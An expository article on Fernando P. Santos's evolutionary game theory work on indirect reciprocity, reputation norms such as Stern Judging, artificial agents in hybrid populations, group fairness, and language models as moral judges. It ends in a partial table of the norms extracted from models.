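# Fernando P. Santos on evolutionary game theory and cooperative AI

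## What Santos argues and the model he argues from

Fernando P. Santos is a computer scientist at the University of Amsterdam who studies how cooperation rises and falls in populations of agents that adapt to one another. His main tool is evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread in a population when agents tend to copy strategies with higher payoffs. He applies it to social dilemmas, situations in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate. Much of his work concerns indirect reciprocity, a way out of such dilemmas in which agents earn a good reputation by helping others and third parties later reward them for it. He has done most of this work with Francisco C. Santos and Jorge M. Pacheco in Lisbon and, more recently, with Alexandre Pires in Amsterdam.

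Santos argues that artificial intelligence can both influence cooperation and help researchers study it. In *Dynamics of Cooperation and Conflict in Multiagent Systems* (2023), the abstract of a talk at the AAAI conference on AI, he writes that algorithmic recommendations and new ways of interacting offer chances to encourage cooperation and ease conflict, and that learning algorithms let researchers simulate more sophisticated agents. He describes his own work as mapping interaction rules and incentives onto the long-run patterns that emerge in a population. *Prosocial dynamics in multiagent systems* (2024), an article that grew out of the same talk, poses three questions: how AI can enable cooperation where helping is socially desirable but leaves the helper worse off, how adaptive populations behave over time under such dilemmas, and how to design incentives for cooperation among learning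 agents.

These are statements of a research agenda. The advice to designers is plainer in his joint work. In *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, Pires and Santos (2025) call it essential that designers of socially interactive agents consider the effects on long-term human cooperation. The reasoning is that a system can look harmless in any single exchange and still change which behaviour succeeds. People who copy successful behaviour then spread the change far beyond that exchange. A population model could catch this effect, which a test of one conversation would miss, but only if its assumptions about how people copy and judge one another are roughly right.

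Santos is an associate professor at Amsterdam's Informatics Institute, where he leads the Prosocial Dynamics Lab. He completed his doctorate in Lisbon in 2018 and then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Princeton. In a statement from when he was an assistant professor, he said he taught data science, fairness and transparency in AI, and modules or guest lectures on evolutionary game theory, multiagent systems and network science.

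In July 2026 Santos presented his work on reputation in a seminar for the Cooperative AI Foundation. The announcement, Cooperative AI's *Cooperation Through Reputation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), describes models of increasing complexity. He starts from an evolutionary model of cooperation under different social norms. He then replaces copying with reinforcement learning, in which each agent learns from its own rewards, and lets agents belong to several groups, so that they may learn to reciprocate only within their own groups. Finally, language models assign the reputations.

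### The donation game

Two agents meet, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor can cooperate, giving the recipient a benefit b at a cost c to itself, or defect, which leaves both payoffs unchanged. Because b > c > 0, a population in which everyone cooperates does better than one in which nobody does, but each donor does better by defecting. The benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, measures the recipient's gain relative to the donor's loss.

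Each agent has a reputation, good or bad, and a donor may act on it. Pires and Santos write a strategy as two numbers, the probability of helping a recipient whom the donor considers good and the probability of helping one whom it considers bad. They allow three strategies:

- always cooperate, (1, 1);
- always defect, (0, 0);
- the discriminator, (1, 0), which helps recipients it considers good and refuses those it considers bad.

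In these models, observers assign reputations using a social norm, a rule for labeling a donor good or bad after seeing the donor act. A norm has four entries, (d_GC, d_GD, d_BC, d_BD), each of which is the probability that the observer labels the donor good. The first subscript gives the recipient's reputation according to the observer (G for good, B for bad), and the second gives the donor's action (C for cooperate, D for defect). If every entry is 0 or 1, there are sixteen possible norms, and Pires and Santos concentrate on four of them.

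| Norm | (d_GC, d_GD, d_BC, d_BD) | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image Score | (1, 0, 1, 0) | good | bad |
| Simple Standing | (1, 0, 1, 1) | good | good |
| Stern Judging | (1, 0, 0, 1) | bad | good |
| Shunning | (1, 0, 0, 0) | bad | bad |

The norms agree about good recipients: helping them is good and refusing them is bad. They differ only in the last two entries, and between them they cover every way of filling those two with zeros and ones. (In the methods section of *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), by Pires, Samson and colleagues, the entries for Stern Judging appear as (1, 0, 0, 0). This is a misprint, since those are Shunning's entries and the definition in words beside them is the correct one.)

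### How strategies spread

An agent's average payoff is F = bR − cD, where R is the probability that it receives help as a recipient and D is the probability that it gives help as a donor. Both depend on who else is in the population and on everyone's reputation.

From time to time an agent compares its payoff with that of another agent chosen at random, and copies the other's strategy with probability

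1 / (1 + exp(−β × (F_other − F_own))).

The number β is the strength of selection. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and at very high β the agent always copies whoever earns more. With β = 1, the value in both 2025 papers, an agent has a 98% chance of copying another that earns 4 more than it does, and a 2% chance of copying one that earns 4 less. Occasionally (1% of the time in those papers) an agent mutates instead, taking up another strategy at random, so no strategy disappears for good.

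Two assumptions keep the mathematics manageable. Any agent can meet any other. Reputations also change much faster than strategies, so the modellers let reputations settle before they compute payoffs. The state of the population is then the number of agents using each strategy. For 100 agents and three strategies there are 5,151 states, and copying and mutation move the population between them one agent at a time. Pires and Santos use the probabilities of these moves to calculate the share of time the population spends in each state over the long run. The cooperation index averages over those states to give the long-run share of interactions in which the donor helps, from 0 to 1.

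### One defector among discriminators

Suppose b = 5, c = 1, and nobody makes errors. Reputations are public, so everyone shares one opinion of each agent. Every agent donates once and receives once per round, and labels change at the end of the round.

In a population of discriminators who all have good reputations, everyone helps. Each agent loses 1 by helping and gains 5 from being helped, for a net payoff of 4 per round. A single defector who starts with a good reputation gets 5 in the first round, more than anyone else, because it receives help without giving any. But all four norms assign a bad reputation to an agent that refuses to help a good recipient, so discriminators refuse to help the defector from the next round on, and it gets 0. After two rounds the defector has 5 and a typical discriminator has 8.

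The choice of norm first matters when the discriminator who meets the defector refuses to help it. Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, d_BD is 1, so this discriminator stays good and the next donor helps it. Under Image Score and Shunning, d_BD is 0, so it becomes bad for following its strategy, and its donor in the next round refuses to help it. If it helps a good recipient in that round, it recovers its reputation, but its payoff for that round is −1, and the donor who refused it is now bad.

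Under Image Score or Shunning, a discriminator ends a round with a good reputation only if its recipient had one. Whenever the defector draws a good recipient, one fewer discriminator can end the round good, and the number of good agents falls by one. In a population of discriminators nothing raises that number again, so a single defector eventually leaves everyone with a bad reputation and no one helping. Agents who always cooperate can stop this decline under Image Score, since they help bad recipients and stay good. Under Shunning, even they become bad when they help a bad recipient.

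Results from the full model, which includes copying, mutation and small errors, support the division. With public reputations, 100 agents and b/c = 5, Pires and colleagues report a cooperation index of about 0.96 for Stern Judging, 0.75 for Simple Standing, 0.51 for Image Score and 0.24 for Shunning. The gap between the top two must come from d_BC, the only entry in which they differ. A plausible reason is that under Simple Standing, agents who help everyone never lose their good reputation, so they can multiply, and defectors can easily exploit a population full of them. Stern Judging gives these agents a bad reputation when they help a defector.

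The evidence that people judge in these ways is mixed. Santos, Pacheco and Santos (2021), in *The complexity of human cooperation under indirect reciprocity*, review laboratory experiments in which participants tended to help those who had been generous to others, as Image Score predicts. They also note that labelling justified refusals bad seems at odds with evidence that people value those who retaliate against defectors. In one experiment, information about a partner's previous partners raised cooperation further. In another, participants struggled to apply standing, the family of norms that excuses justified refusals, because it demands a lot of working memory.

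### The 2018 search for simple norms

Santos's best-known paper on reputation, *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, addresses that difficulty. In it, Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018) asked whether more elaborate moral rules produce more cooperation. In *The simple logic of cooperation*, his account of the study, Santos dates the idea to late 2013 and recalls that the proposal contained tens of thousands of norms "begging for a long and tedious computational analysis".

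Under a first-order norm, an observer judges a donor only by its action. A second-order norm, such as Stern Judging, adds the recipient's reputation, a third-order norm adds the donor's own, and a fourth-order norm adds the recipient's previous reputation. Each of these four facts has two possible values, so there are sixteen possible situations. A norm assigns good or bad to each, which gives 2^16 = 65,536 norms. A donor has yet to choose its action, so its decision can depend only on the other three facts, which gives eight situations and 2^8 = 256 strategies. Santos and colleagues simulated populations of 50 agents under each norm, with all 256 strategies available, b = 5, c = 1, small error rates and public reputations, and recorded the cooperation index.

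They measured a norm's complexity by writing it as a logical formula, a list of alternatives joined by "or", and counting the terms in the shortest version:

- Image Score needs one term: the donor helped.
- Simple Standing needs two: the donor helped, or the recipient was bad.
- Stern Judging needs four: the donor helped and the recipient was good, or the donor refused and the recipient was bad.

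Complexity runs from 0, for a norm under which everyone is judged good, to 32. (The 2021 review gives Simple Standing a complexity of 3, but the formula it counts has a shorter equivalent.) Earlier psychological research found that this measure predicts fairly well how easily people learn a concept.

Only about 0.2% of the 65,536 norms, or some 130, kept the cooperation index above 0.9. Stern Judging was among them, and it was simpler than any third- or fourth-order norm that matched it. Beyond a complexity of 4, extra conditions did not increase cooperation.

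Simple Standing, which theorists had ranked beside Stern Judging among second-order norms, no longer sustained high cooperation once agents could choose from all 256 strategies. How well a norm does therefore depends partly on which strategies the modeller includes, which matters for the later papers because their agents have only three.

Santos and colleagues then looked for what the successful fourth-order norms had in common. They call an individual "enduring" good or bad if its present and previous reputations agree. Under the successful norms, donors become good if they help an enduring good individual and bad if they refuse one. Donors who are already good stay good if they refuse an enduring bad individual and become bad if they help one. Stern Judging fits this pattern without using past reputations. Simple Standing does not, because a donor who helps an enduring bad individual stays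 good. When the simulation also penalized agents for using complex strategies, the more sophisticated fourth-order norms stopped supporting cooperation, while norms of complexity 4 still reached the highest levels.

The paper connects this with developmental psychology, citing work in which very young children preferred characters who had harmed those who hindered others. The parallel is only suggestive, because a preference for seeing wrongdoers punished is compatible with Stern Judging but could have other sources, and the paper has no human data of its own. INESC-ID, the Lisbon institute where Santos worked, announced that the results may offer clues for policy-making and the design of web reputation systems. The paper is more cautious, noting similarities to findings about online platforms but adding that the model would need changes before it applied to them.

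Short rules can also sustain cooperation in games with more than two players. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied public goods games, in which each member of a group may pay into a pot that grows and is then shared equally. In groups of three, they found 128 pairings of norm and strategy that keep cooperation stable even when the pot grows by only a tenth. All 128 follow one rule, "all good, help; one bad, halt", which fixes five of a norm's twelve entries and leaves the other seven free. Under 12 of the 128 pairings, however, a population that starts with too many bad reputations never recovers, a danger that Wei and colleagues say is absent from games between pairs.

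### When observers disagree

Stern Judging succeeds in these results because reputations are public. When reputations are private, each observer holds its own opinion of every agent, and a single memory error is enough to make observers disagree.

Suppose a donor considers a recipient bad and refuses to help. An observer who also considers the recipient bad sees the refusal as justified. Another observer, who considers the recipient good, sees it as selfish and, under both Stern Judging and Simple Standing, labels the donor bad. The two observers now disagree about the donor too, so the next agent who refuses to help the donor will divide opinion in the same way. This is the punishment dilemma. Discriminators must refuse to help defectors to keep defection from being advantageous, but each refusal risks looking unjustified to someone and being punished.

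Stern Judging suffers most, because an observer who disagrees with the donor about the recipient will condemn the donor's help as readily as its refusal. Suppose each observer considers any given agent good with probability one half, independently of what others think. An agent that always defects earns a good label half the time, when the observer considers the recipient bad. An agent that always cooperates also earns one half the time, when the observer considers the recipient good. A discriminator earns one when it and the observer agree about the recipient, which also happens half the time. All three strategies end up with the same reputation, so the labels carry no information, and new judgments keep them that way indefinitely. Everyone receives help equally often, so defectors, who never help, earn the most.

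Pires and Santos find this collapse in their model. With private reputations, cooperation stays close to zero under Simple Standing, Stern Judging and Shunning, even when b is much larger than c. Image Score is the exception because its observers judge only what the donor did, so they don't need to agree about the recipient. But even under Image Score, the cooperation index stays below 0.65 in the cases they plot, and helping becomes as common as refusing only when the benefit-to-cost ratio is high.

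Reputations can lie anywhere between fully private and fully public, and gossip makes them more public. Pires and colleagues model gossip as rounds in which one agent, picked at random, adopts another's opinions. If t is the number of rounds divided by the population size, disagreement falls to e^(−t) of its original level, so one round per member of the population leaves about 37%. The 2021 review by Santos and colleagues describes another remedy, due to Radzvilavicius and colleagues, in which observers judge a donor by what the donor believed about the recipient. This reduces disagreement without a central record, but observers must know or guess what the donor believed. Pires and Santos try a third approach, in which the adapting agents interact with an artificial agent whose designer has fixed its strategy.

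## Artificial agents placed among humans

Santos argued for placing artificial agents among humans before he had a reputation model that included them. Paiva, Santos and Santos (2018), in *Engineering Pro-Sociality with Autonomous Agents*, proposed that a minority of carefully engineered agents could tip a population into cooperation. Large groups often face tipping points, and the three researchers thought agents might help a population past one, or create one where none existed. The agents might do this by making actions more visible or by advertising reputations and shared risks. The researchers also expected these agents to face competition from others built to serve the interests of a few, such as the bots that spread misinformation on Twitter.

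The proposal came without results. In 2019 Santos, Pacheco, Paiva and Santos followed it with a model of fairness in a hybrid population of artificial agents and adapting agents that represent humans. The agents played a group version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a resource and others can reject the offer. Pires and Santos (2024), in *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, count this model among several studies in which even small numbers of artificial agents almost always increased cooperation. They then asked whether the same holds when cooperation depends on reputation.

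### A few discriminators, with public reputations

The population has 100 agents, with a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 2 and error rates of 1%. Without artificial agents, almost everyone defects. With four artificial discriminators, cooperation rises sharply under Image Score, Simple Standing and Stern Judging, but not under Shunning.

A stripped-down version of the model shows how so few agents can matter. Take a population of defectors and discriminators only, under Simple Standing or Stern Judging, with no errors. Let x be the share of discriminators, artificial ones included, and g the share of agents with a good reputation. Every discriminator is good. A defector is good only if the recipient it last refused was bad, which happens with probability 1 − g. So g = x + (1 − x)(1 − g), or g = 1/(2 − x). A discriminator gets help from all other discriminators and pays to help every good recipient,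 while a defector pays nothing and gets help only when it is good. The discriminator's payoff exceeds the defector's by

(bx − c) / (2 − x),

which is positive only if x is greater than c/b. At b/c = 2, discriminators must make up half the population before discriminating pays. Four agents in a hundred come nowhere near that.

The four matter because they never switch. Copying is noisy: with β = 1 and x = 0.04, a defector that compares itself with a discriminator copies it 38% of the time, even though the discriminator earns less. Adapting discriminators go back to defecting more readily than that, but the artificial ones stay and defectors go on copying them. If a is the share of artificial discriminators in the population, discriminators gain ground at a given x whenever

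a > x × (1 − exp(−β(c − bx)/(2 − x))).

With β = 1, this holds all the way up to x = c/b if a is above about 6% for b/c = 2, or about 13% for b/c = 1.1. The full model gives similar figures. Pires and Santos report that cooperation becomes almost universal under Simple Standing and Stern Judging at about 5% and 15% respectively. (Their text prints "0.05%" and "0.15%", but one agent in 100 is already 1%, and the axes of their figures show fractions.)

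In the same formula, the minority has to be larger as β grows, because agents copy lower earners less often. At very high β, the required minority approaches c/b. A tiny minority can therefore tip the population only if people sometimes copy others who earn less than they do. Pires and Santos checked part of this by forbidding adapting agents to copy artificial ones. The effect became weaker but kept its pattern, so payoffs matter too, because each artificial discriminator is one fewer that the adapting agents have to supply.

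Artificial agents that help everyone do much less to promote cooperation. Such an agent adds as much to a defector's payoff as to a cooperator's, so the defector's payoff is still higher by the cost of cooperating. In *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, a summary of his doctoral work, Pires (2025) writes that these agents give humans an incentive to defect. The 2024 results show a milder effect, with cooperation among the adapting agents largely unchanged.

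A few unconditional defectors, however, destroy whatever cooperation exists, under every norm and even when b is high. A likely reason is that they cannot die out. Ordinarily, a defector whom discriminators refuse to help earns little and copies someone else. An artificial defector never changes strategy, so it keeps provoking refusals, which give discriminators bad reputations under Image Score and Shunning, and others can still copy it. A small minority of artificial agents can therefore undermine cooperation as well as promote it if their designer is careless or hostile.

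Pires and Santos also fixed the artificial agents' reputations, to represent a public that always trusts machines or never does. Discriminators whom everyone always considers good raise cooperation under all four norms, including Shunning. Under Shunning the only way to become good is to help a good recipient, and these agents are always good recipients. Except under Shunning, small numbers of discriminators whom everyone considers bad also raise cooperation, because they reward cooperators. In larger numbers they reduce cooperation, because they refuse to help one another and other discriminators refuse to help them.

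### One machine, with private reputations

In 2025, Pires and Santos made the problem harder by making reputations private, which introduces the punishment dilemma. They replaced the scattered agents with a single one, or equivalently with many that share one database of reputations. In any interaction, a human meets this agent with probability τ. Humans never copy the agent, whereas such copying produced much of the effect in the earlier model. They also judge it only by its actions, in effect by Image Score, whatever norm they apply to each other. Pires and Santos base this assumption on research in which people judged humans mainly by their intentions and machines mainly by their actions.

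The agent can tell cooperators from defectors because it takes part in interactions itself. When it watches two humans, its judgment of the donor depends on how it has judged the recipient, and under Stern Judging it considers even a defector good after they refuse someone it considers bad. When a human chooses whether to help the agent, the agent is the recipient, and in the model's equations it always counts itself as good. Under all four norms, it therefore judges the human good for helping and bad for refusing. It then helps those it has labelled good and refuses the rest.

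People who judge the machine only by whether it helps can agree about it even if they disagree about everyone else. Once it helps often enough, most of them consider it good, and a person who refuses to help it looks selfish to nearly everyone.

Under Image Score and Simple Standing, cooperation spreads even if τ, how often people meet the artificial agent, is low. Stern Judging and Shunning need a higher τ, at which cooperation jumps from almost nothing to almost universal. Setting errors to zero in the model's equations suggests why the change is so abrupt. If everyone already cooperates, a lone defector saves c but loses the agent's help, worth τb. Defecting is therefore worse than cooperating once τ exceeds c/b, which is 0.2 when b/c = 5.

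Cooperation is harder to reach from a population of defectors. Under Stern Judging, the agent considers a defector good with probability (1 − τ)/(2 − τ) and a rare cooperator good with probability 1/(2 − τ). The extra help the cooperator receives is worth bτ²/(2 − τ), which exceeds c only when τ is above about 0.54. When τ is between 0.2 and 0.54, a population of either cooperators or defectors can sustain itself. Chance can move a small population to cooperation at a lower τ, but a machine that takes part in a fifth to a half of all interactions is not marginal. The abstract's claim that "limited interactions" suffice fits Image Score and Simple Standing better than the other two norms.

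Agreement and cooperation do not always rise together. Under Shunning, people without the machine agree quite well because they consider nearly everyone bad. The machine lets some of them earn good reputations, which increases both disagreement and cooperation. Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, disagreement falls as cooperation rises. But if humans judge the machine by Stern Judging too, they disagree as much as before, and cooperation still rises sharply, at an even lower benefit-to-cost ratio. In that case the machine's own opinions produce the cooperation, and humans still face the punishment dilemma among themselves.

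Most humans in the successful populations end up as unconditional cooperators, with a minority of discriminators. Pires and Santos describe this as people delegating discrimination to the machine. When everyone has a good reputation, discriminators and unconditional cooperators behave alike, and if the machine punishes defectors, human discriminators have little left to do. The population then depends on the machine. If its operator switched it off, few people would refuse to help defectors.

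### Samaritans and mimics

Other modellers have found more use for machines that help everyone. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023), a preprint from The Anh Han's group at Teesside University, compared "Samaritan" AI, which always cooperates, with "Discriminatory" AI, which cooperates only with cooperators. Samaritans produced more cooperation when selection was weak, while discriminators produced more when it was strong. The published version, *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), reported the same result.

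The preprint's equations for a very large population make the comparison exact. Let a again be the share of artificial agents, and let humans play the donation game. Samaritans never make cooperation pay, since defectors always earn c more, but they serve as role models. They bring every human to cooperate if

a > 1 − e^(−βc).

With c = 1, Samaritans must make up about 10% of the population at β = 0.1, 63% at β = 1 and over 99% at β = 5. The preprint's general formula gives these shares, but its simplified version contains a slip. Discriminators instead change payoffs, so that cooperating earns more than defecting when their share of the population, a, is greater than c/b. At b/c = 2, that threshold is half the population, whatever the value of β, and fewer Samaritans than discriminators are needed only when β is below about 0.7.

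The two groups' results differ mainly because their assumptions differ. Booker and colleagues leave out reputations and give their discriminators perfect knowledge of what a partner will do. These discriminators mirror whoever they meet, so a defector never sees one cooperate and never copies it. In the 2024 model of Pires and Santos, adapting agents can adopt discrimination and can copy the machines that use it. In their 2025 model, nobody copies the machine, which removes the Samaritan's only advantage, and β is 1, a value at which Samaritans would do poorly anyway. The choice between Samaritan and discriminating machines depends on how strongly real people respond to differences in payoff, which neither group has measured.

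Han's group has since moved towards enforcement, at least in one setting. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) studies an ultimatum game in which each agent is permanently a proposer or a receiver, as employers and job applicants are. Machines that rejected unfair offers spread fairness much better than machines that made generous offers. Under very strong selection, generous machine proposers had no effect on their own, whereas it took about 58 strict machine receivers alongside 100 human receivers to establish fairness. Machine proposers that predicted what each receiver would accept and offered a fair share only to those who insisted on one did better than either.

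A model from Michigan State University, presented in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024), also counts against simply adding cooperators. It uses a public goods game in groups of five, where each contribution is 1 and the pot is multiplied by r. A contributor gets back only r/5 of its own payment, so contributing pays only if r is at least 5. Artificial agents that must always contribute do not change this threshold, because they benefit contributors and free-riders equally. Letting players control the agents does not lower it either, because players make the agents contribute and keep their own money.

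The threshold falls only if the agents copy the player. If a share ρ of a player's four partners does so, each payment brings in 4ρ others, and contributing pays once

r ≥ 5 / (1 + 4ρ).

With half the partners copying, r needs to be only 1.67. As in the 2025 model of Pires and Santos, players never imitate the machines, so a machine can influence them only through payoffs, by treating contributors better than free-riders. The models differ in the information the machine needs. Hintze and Adami's agents copy the player's present behaviour without error, which Hintze and Adami acknowledge is an idealisation. Discriminators rely only on a reputation, which may be wrong.

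### Experiments with people

The two papers by Pires and Santos didn't test humans. Santos has worked on experiments with humans, but none reproduces the models in those papers. In *The Effect of Agent-Based Feedback on Prosociality in Social Dilemmas* (2025), by Renoux, Correia and colleagues, five farmers try to keep a pest off their land for 15 rounds. Each receives 5 coins a round and may pay some into a common fund. If the fund collects C coins, it stops the pest that round with probability 0.2C/(1 + 0.2C), so if everyone pays 3 coins, the chance is 75%. A farmer whose land the pest reaches loses everything.

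Each participant played with four partners whom the researchers presented as human, but the partners and the pest all followed scripts. In three groups, a cartoon character called Pat the Bot commented after six of the rounds. Pat reminded one group how the dilemma worked, told a second about the consequences of different contributions, and gave a third a mixture of the two. A control group never saw Pat. Renoux and colleagues expected the mixture to work best and the reminders to work least well.

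Among the 265 participants in the analysis, the number of coins left at the end did not differ significantly between groups. In the rounds just after a comment, people who had read the reminders contributed 3.62 coins on average, against 3.22 in the control group. Comments about consequences did not raise contributions (3.13 coins), and in an exploratory analysis, mentioning a player's own bonus may have lowered them. The short-term gain from reminders is less certain than its p-value of 0.003 suggests, because the test must have treated each person's six rounds as independent observations. The test statistic is far too large to have come from one value per participant.

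Pat had no reputation and no help to withhold, so the result provides little evidence about discriminators. It is more relevant to the 2018 proposal that machines might encourage cooperation by, among other things, drawing attention to collective risks. Drawing attention to those risks worked only briefly here, if at all.

Neto, Pires and colleagues (2025), including Santos, tested reputation more closely in *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions*. Children aged 8 to 10 watched a robot play a game with another child, then played it with the robot themselves. Of the 116 children in the analysis, 81% cooperated with a robot they had seen cooperate, against 36% with one they had seen refuse. The children evidently gave the robot a reputation and acted on it. But in this game players benefit from cooperating if their partner does too, so the children needed trust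 more than generosity, and the study did not measure whether they then treated each other differently.

Evidence from adults also somewhat supports the idea that unconditional kindness is a poor strategy for a machine. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports an experiment in which 1,152 people played social dilemmas with language-model agents acting as selfish, cooperative or fair characters. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as human partners did, although these agents sometimes broke promises. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that participants in Japan cooperated with AI as much as with humans, while Americans cooperated with it less. A model in which everyone judges machines by the same norm omits such differences.

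### Machines that withhold help

The models favour a machine that refuses to help some people, and Pires and Santos are uneasy about that conclusion. In the 2024 paper, they raise the ethical problem of letting autonomous systems dictate what counts as acceptable conduct, and distinguish declining to cooperate from actively defecting. They add that the benefits of machines with permanently good reputations do not justify uncritical trust, because the model omits the risks of trusting AI too much. In the 2025 paper, they say they studied discriminating machines to learn their consequences, "not as a support for algorithmic discrimination", and limit their results to reputations that convey only how cooperative someone is.

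That limit is hard to meet because a real system would have to infer cooperativeness from records that also reflect income, disability or who reported whom, and could end up refusing people for those reasons. Central coordination adds another risk. The 2025 model assumes that when the agent misremembers someone's reputation, every copy of it makes the same mistake, so every copy refuses a person with a wrong label. In the model that person soon acts again and gets a new label, but the operator of a real system would have to provide a way to correct the record.

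## Learning agents, group bias and language models as judges

A reputation can be unfair because someone recorded the wrong facts or because the norm treats groups differently. Smit and Santos (2024) study such norms in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*. They divide a population into a majority, 90% of the agents, and a minority. Observers may apply one norm to a donor's conduct towards its own group (the in-group) and another to its conduct towards the other group (the out-group). Each can be any of sixteen norms, giving 256 combinations. Donors may also treat the groups differently. Each of their sixteen possible strategies specifies how to act towards good and bad recipients from each group. Reputations are public, b = 5, c = 1, and errors occur 1% of the time.

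### Which combinations are stable

Smit and Santos first look for evolutionarily stable combinations of a norm and two strategies, one used by everyone in the majority and one, possibly different, used by everyone in the minority. A combination is stable if, once reputations have settled, no single agent could get a higher payoff by switching strategy. They checked all 256 × 16 × 16 = 65,536 combinations. Universal defection is always stable, because a lone helper only lowers its own payoff.

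If the majority always defects, no stable combination has a cooperating minority, even one that helps only its own members. But a cooperating majority can be stable alongside a minority that always defects.

A short calculation, ignoring errors, suggests why. A donor loses c by helping, and its improved reputation lasts only until its next turn as donor. In that time it is a recipient once, on average. If the majority never helps, the donor can only receive help from the minority, whose share of the population is m. Helping therefore returns at most mb on average and can benefit the donor only if m is greater than c/b. With m = 0.1 and b/c = 5, the donor gets back at most half of what it loses. For a majority facing a defecting minority, the same calculation gives 4.5 times the loss. So the asymmetry comes from the sizes of the groups, and a minority larger than 20% might be able to sustain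 cooperation alone.

Smit and Santos also measure fairness, which they define as the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group. The best results on both fairness and cooperation require observers to judge in-group conduct by Stern Judging or Simple Standing, and out-group conduct by either of the same two norms. Observers can therefore use different norms for the two groups and still produce equal outcomes.

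Smit and Santos find it remarkable that cooperation also stays high when observers use Image Score for out-group conduct, because this rule requires no information about outsiders' reputations. But in the appendix, with Stern Judging for the in-group, Image Score for the out-group and b/c = 10, donors help in 87.5% of interactions and fairness is 0.871. Those figures fit a majority that discriminates among its own members and helps every outsider, while the minority helps nobody. (The appendix lists the majority's two strategies in reverse, but that would give a fairness of about 0.1.) The majority is worse off in this case because its members have to help outsiders to keep their good reputations, while outsiders get that help however they behave.

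### Learning instead of copying

A stable state is of little use if agents never reach it. Smit and Santos therefore replace the calculation with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each agent keeps a table with its estimate of what helping and refusing are worth in each of the four cases, and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. After an interaction it updates the relevant estimate:

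new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × payoff.

A donor who helps records a payoff of −c. A recipient credits whatever it receives, b or nothing, to its own latest action as donor, which is how it can discover that helping pays. The simulations use 45 majority and 5 minority agents, 250,000 interactions and 50 runs per norm. The averages at b/c = 10 are well below the predictions:

| In-group norm | Out-group norm | Cooperation, predicted | Cooperation, learned | Fairness, learned |
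|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Stern Judging | 0.971 | 0.652 | 0.909 |
| Stern Judging | Simple Standing | 0.971 | 0.610 | 0.541 |
| Stern Judging | Shunning | 0.965 | 0.718 | 0.727 |
| Simple Standing | Simple Standing | 0.971 | 0.090 | 0.741 |
| Image Score | Image Score | 0.000 | 0.100 | 0.712 |

Of these, only Stern Judging for both groups combines substantial cooperation with high fairness. Smit and Santos write that it comes near the predicted levels, but that overstates the result, which is a third lower. Simple Standing does no better than Image Score, and the little help that remains probably comes from random exploration, which the learners do 10% of the time. Simple Standing also failed in the 2018 search, once agents could choose from 256 strategies. Its good results seem to depend on agents having few options and no need to learn.

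At lower benefit-to-cost ratios, even Stern Judging needs some agents to start as discriminators who ignore group membership. These agents can later learn to behave differently, unlike the artificial agents in the hybrid populations.

### Biased ratings on platforms

On online platforms, group bias enters reputations through users' ratings. In *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings*, Smit and Santos (2026) ask what a platform can do if it cannot remove that bias. Their model has 40 service providers, half from a dominant group and half from a marginalised one. A provider earns 1.2 per job and may spend 1 of it on doing the job well. Users rate honestly, except that with probability ε they give a marginalised provider's good work a bad rating. Each new user sees a list of providers and picks one at random, but is less likely to pick those with bad ratings. Providers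 copy higher earners in their own group.

The platform chooses how many places on the list to guarantee to providers with good ratings. In one case with ten places and ε = 0.3, only the dominant group worked hard when five places were guaranteed, but both groups did when all ten were. But beyond a certain point, guaranteeing more places improves quality only slightly and takes business from marginalised providers, whose good work does not always earn a good rating.

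Reserving some of the guaranteed places for marginalised providers largely removes this trade-off. On a list of 20, the fairest number of reserved places rose from 3 at ε = 0.15 to 9 at ε = 0.5, with almost no effect on quality. Quality barely changes because users in the model never give poor work a good rating, so every well-rated provider did its last job well, and a user loses nothing if one replaces another. The platform does not need to know ε precisely. Even with an uncertainty range 0.7 wide, planning for the worst case gave fairer results than reserving no places. The model assumes that users cannot see a provider's group before choosing, which Smit and Santos call idealised.

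### Twenty-one language models as judges

Reputations may soon depend on language models too. If people ask a chatbot whether an acquaintance behaved well, they may in effect adopt its norm. Pires and colleagues extracted the norms of 21 language models and ran the population model with those norms.

Each prompt tells a short story about two people, say Wei and Mei. The language model learns that it thought well or badly of Mei when it last saw her. Mei then needs help, Wei gives or refuses it, and the language model must call Wei "good" or "bad". The researchers combined five phrasings, 240 ordered pairs of names, nine contexts, two reputations and two actions, for 43,200 prompts in all. Each entry of a model's norm is the share of "good" verdicts among the valid answers to 10,800 of them. A selection shows the range:

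| Model | d_GC | d_GD | d_BC | d_BD | Nearest norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.83 | Stern Judging |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.69 | Simple Standing, roughly |
| Phi-4 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.53 | between Image Score and Simple Standing |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.14 | Image Score |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.01 | between Image Score and Shunning |
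| Grok 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.51 | none |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.84 | none (nearly everyone is good) |

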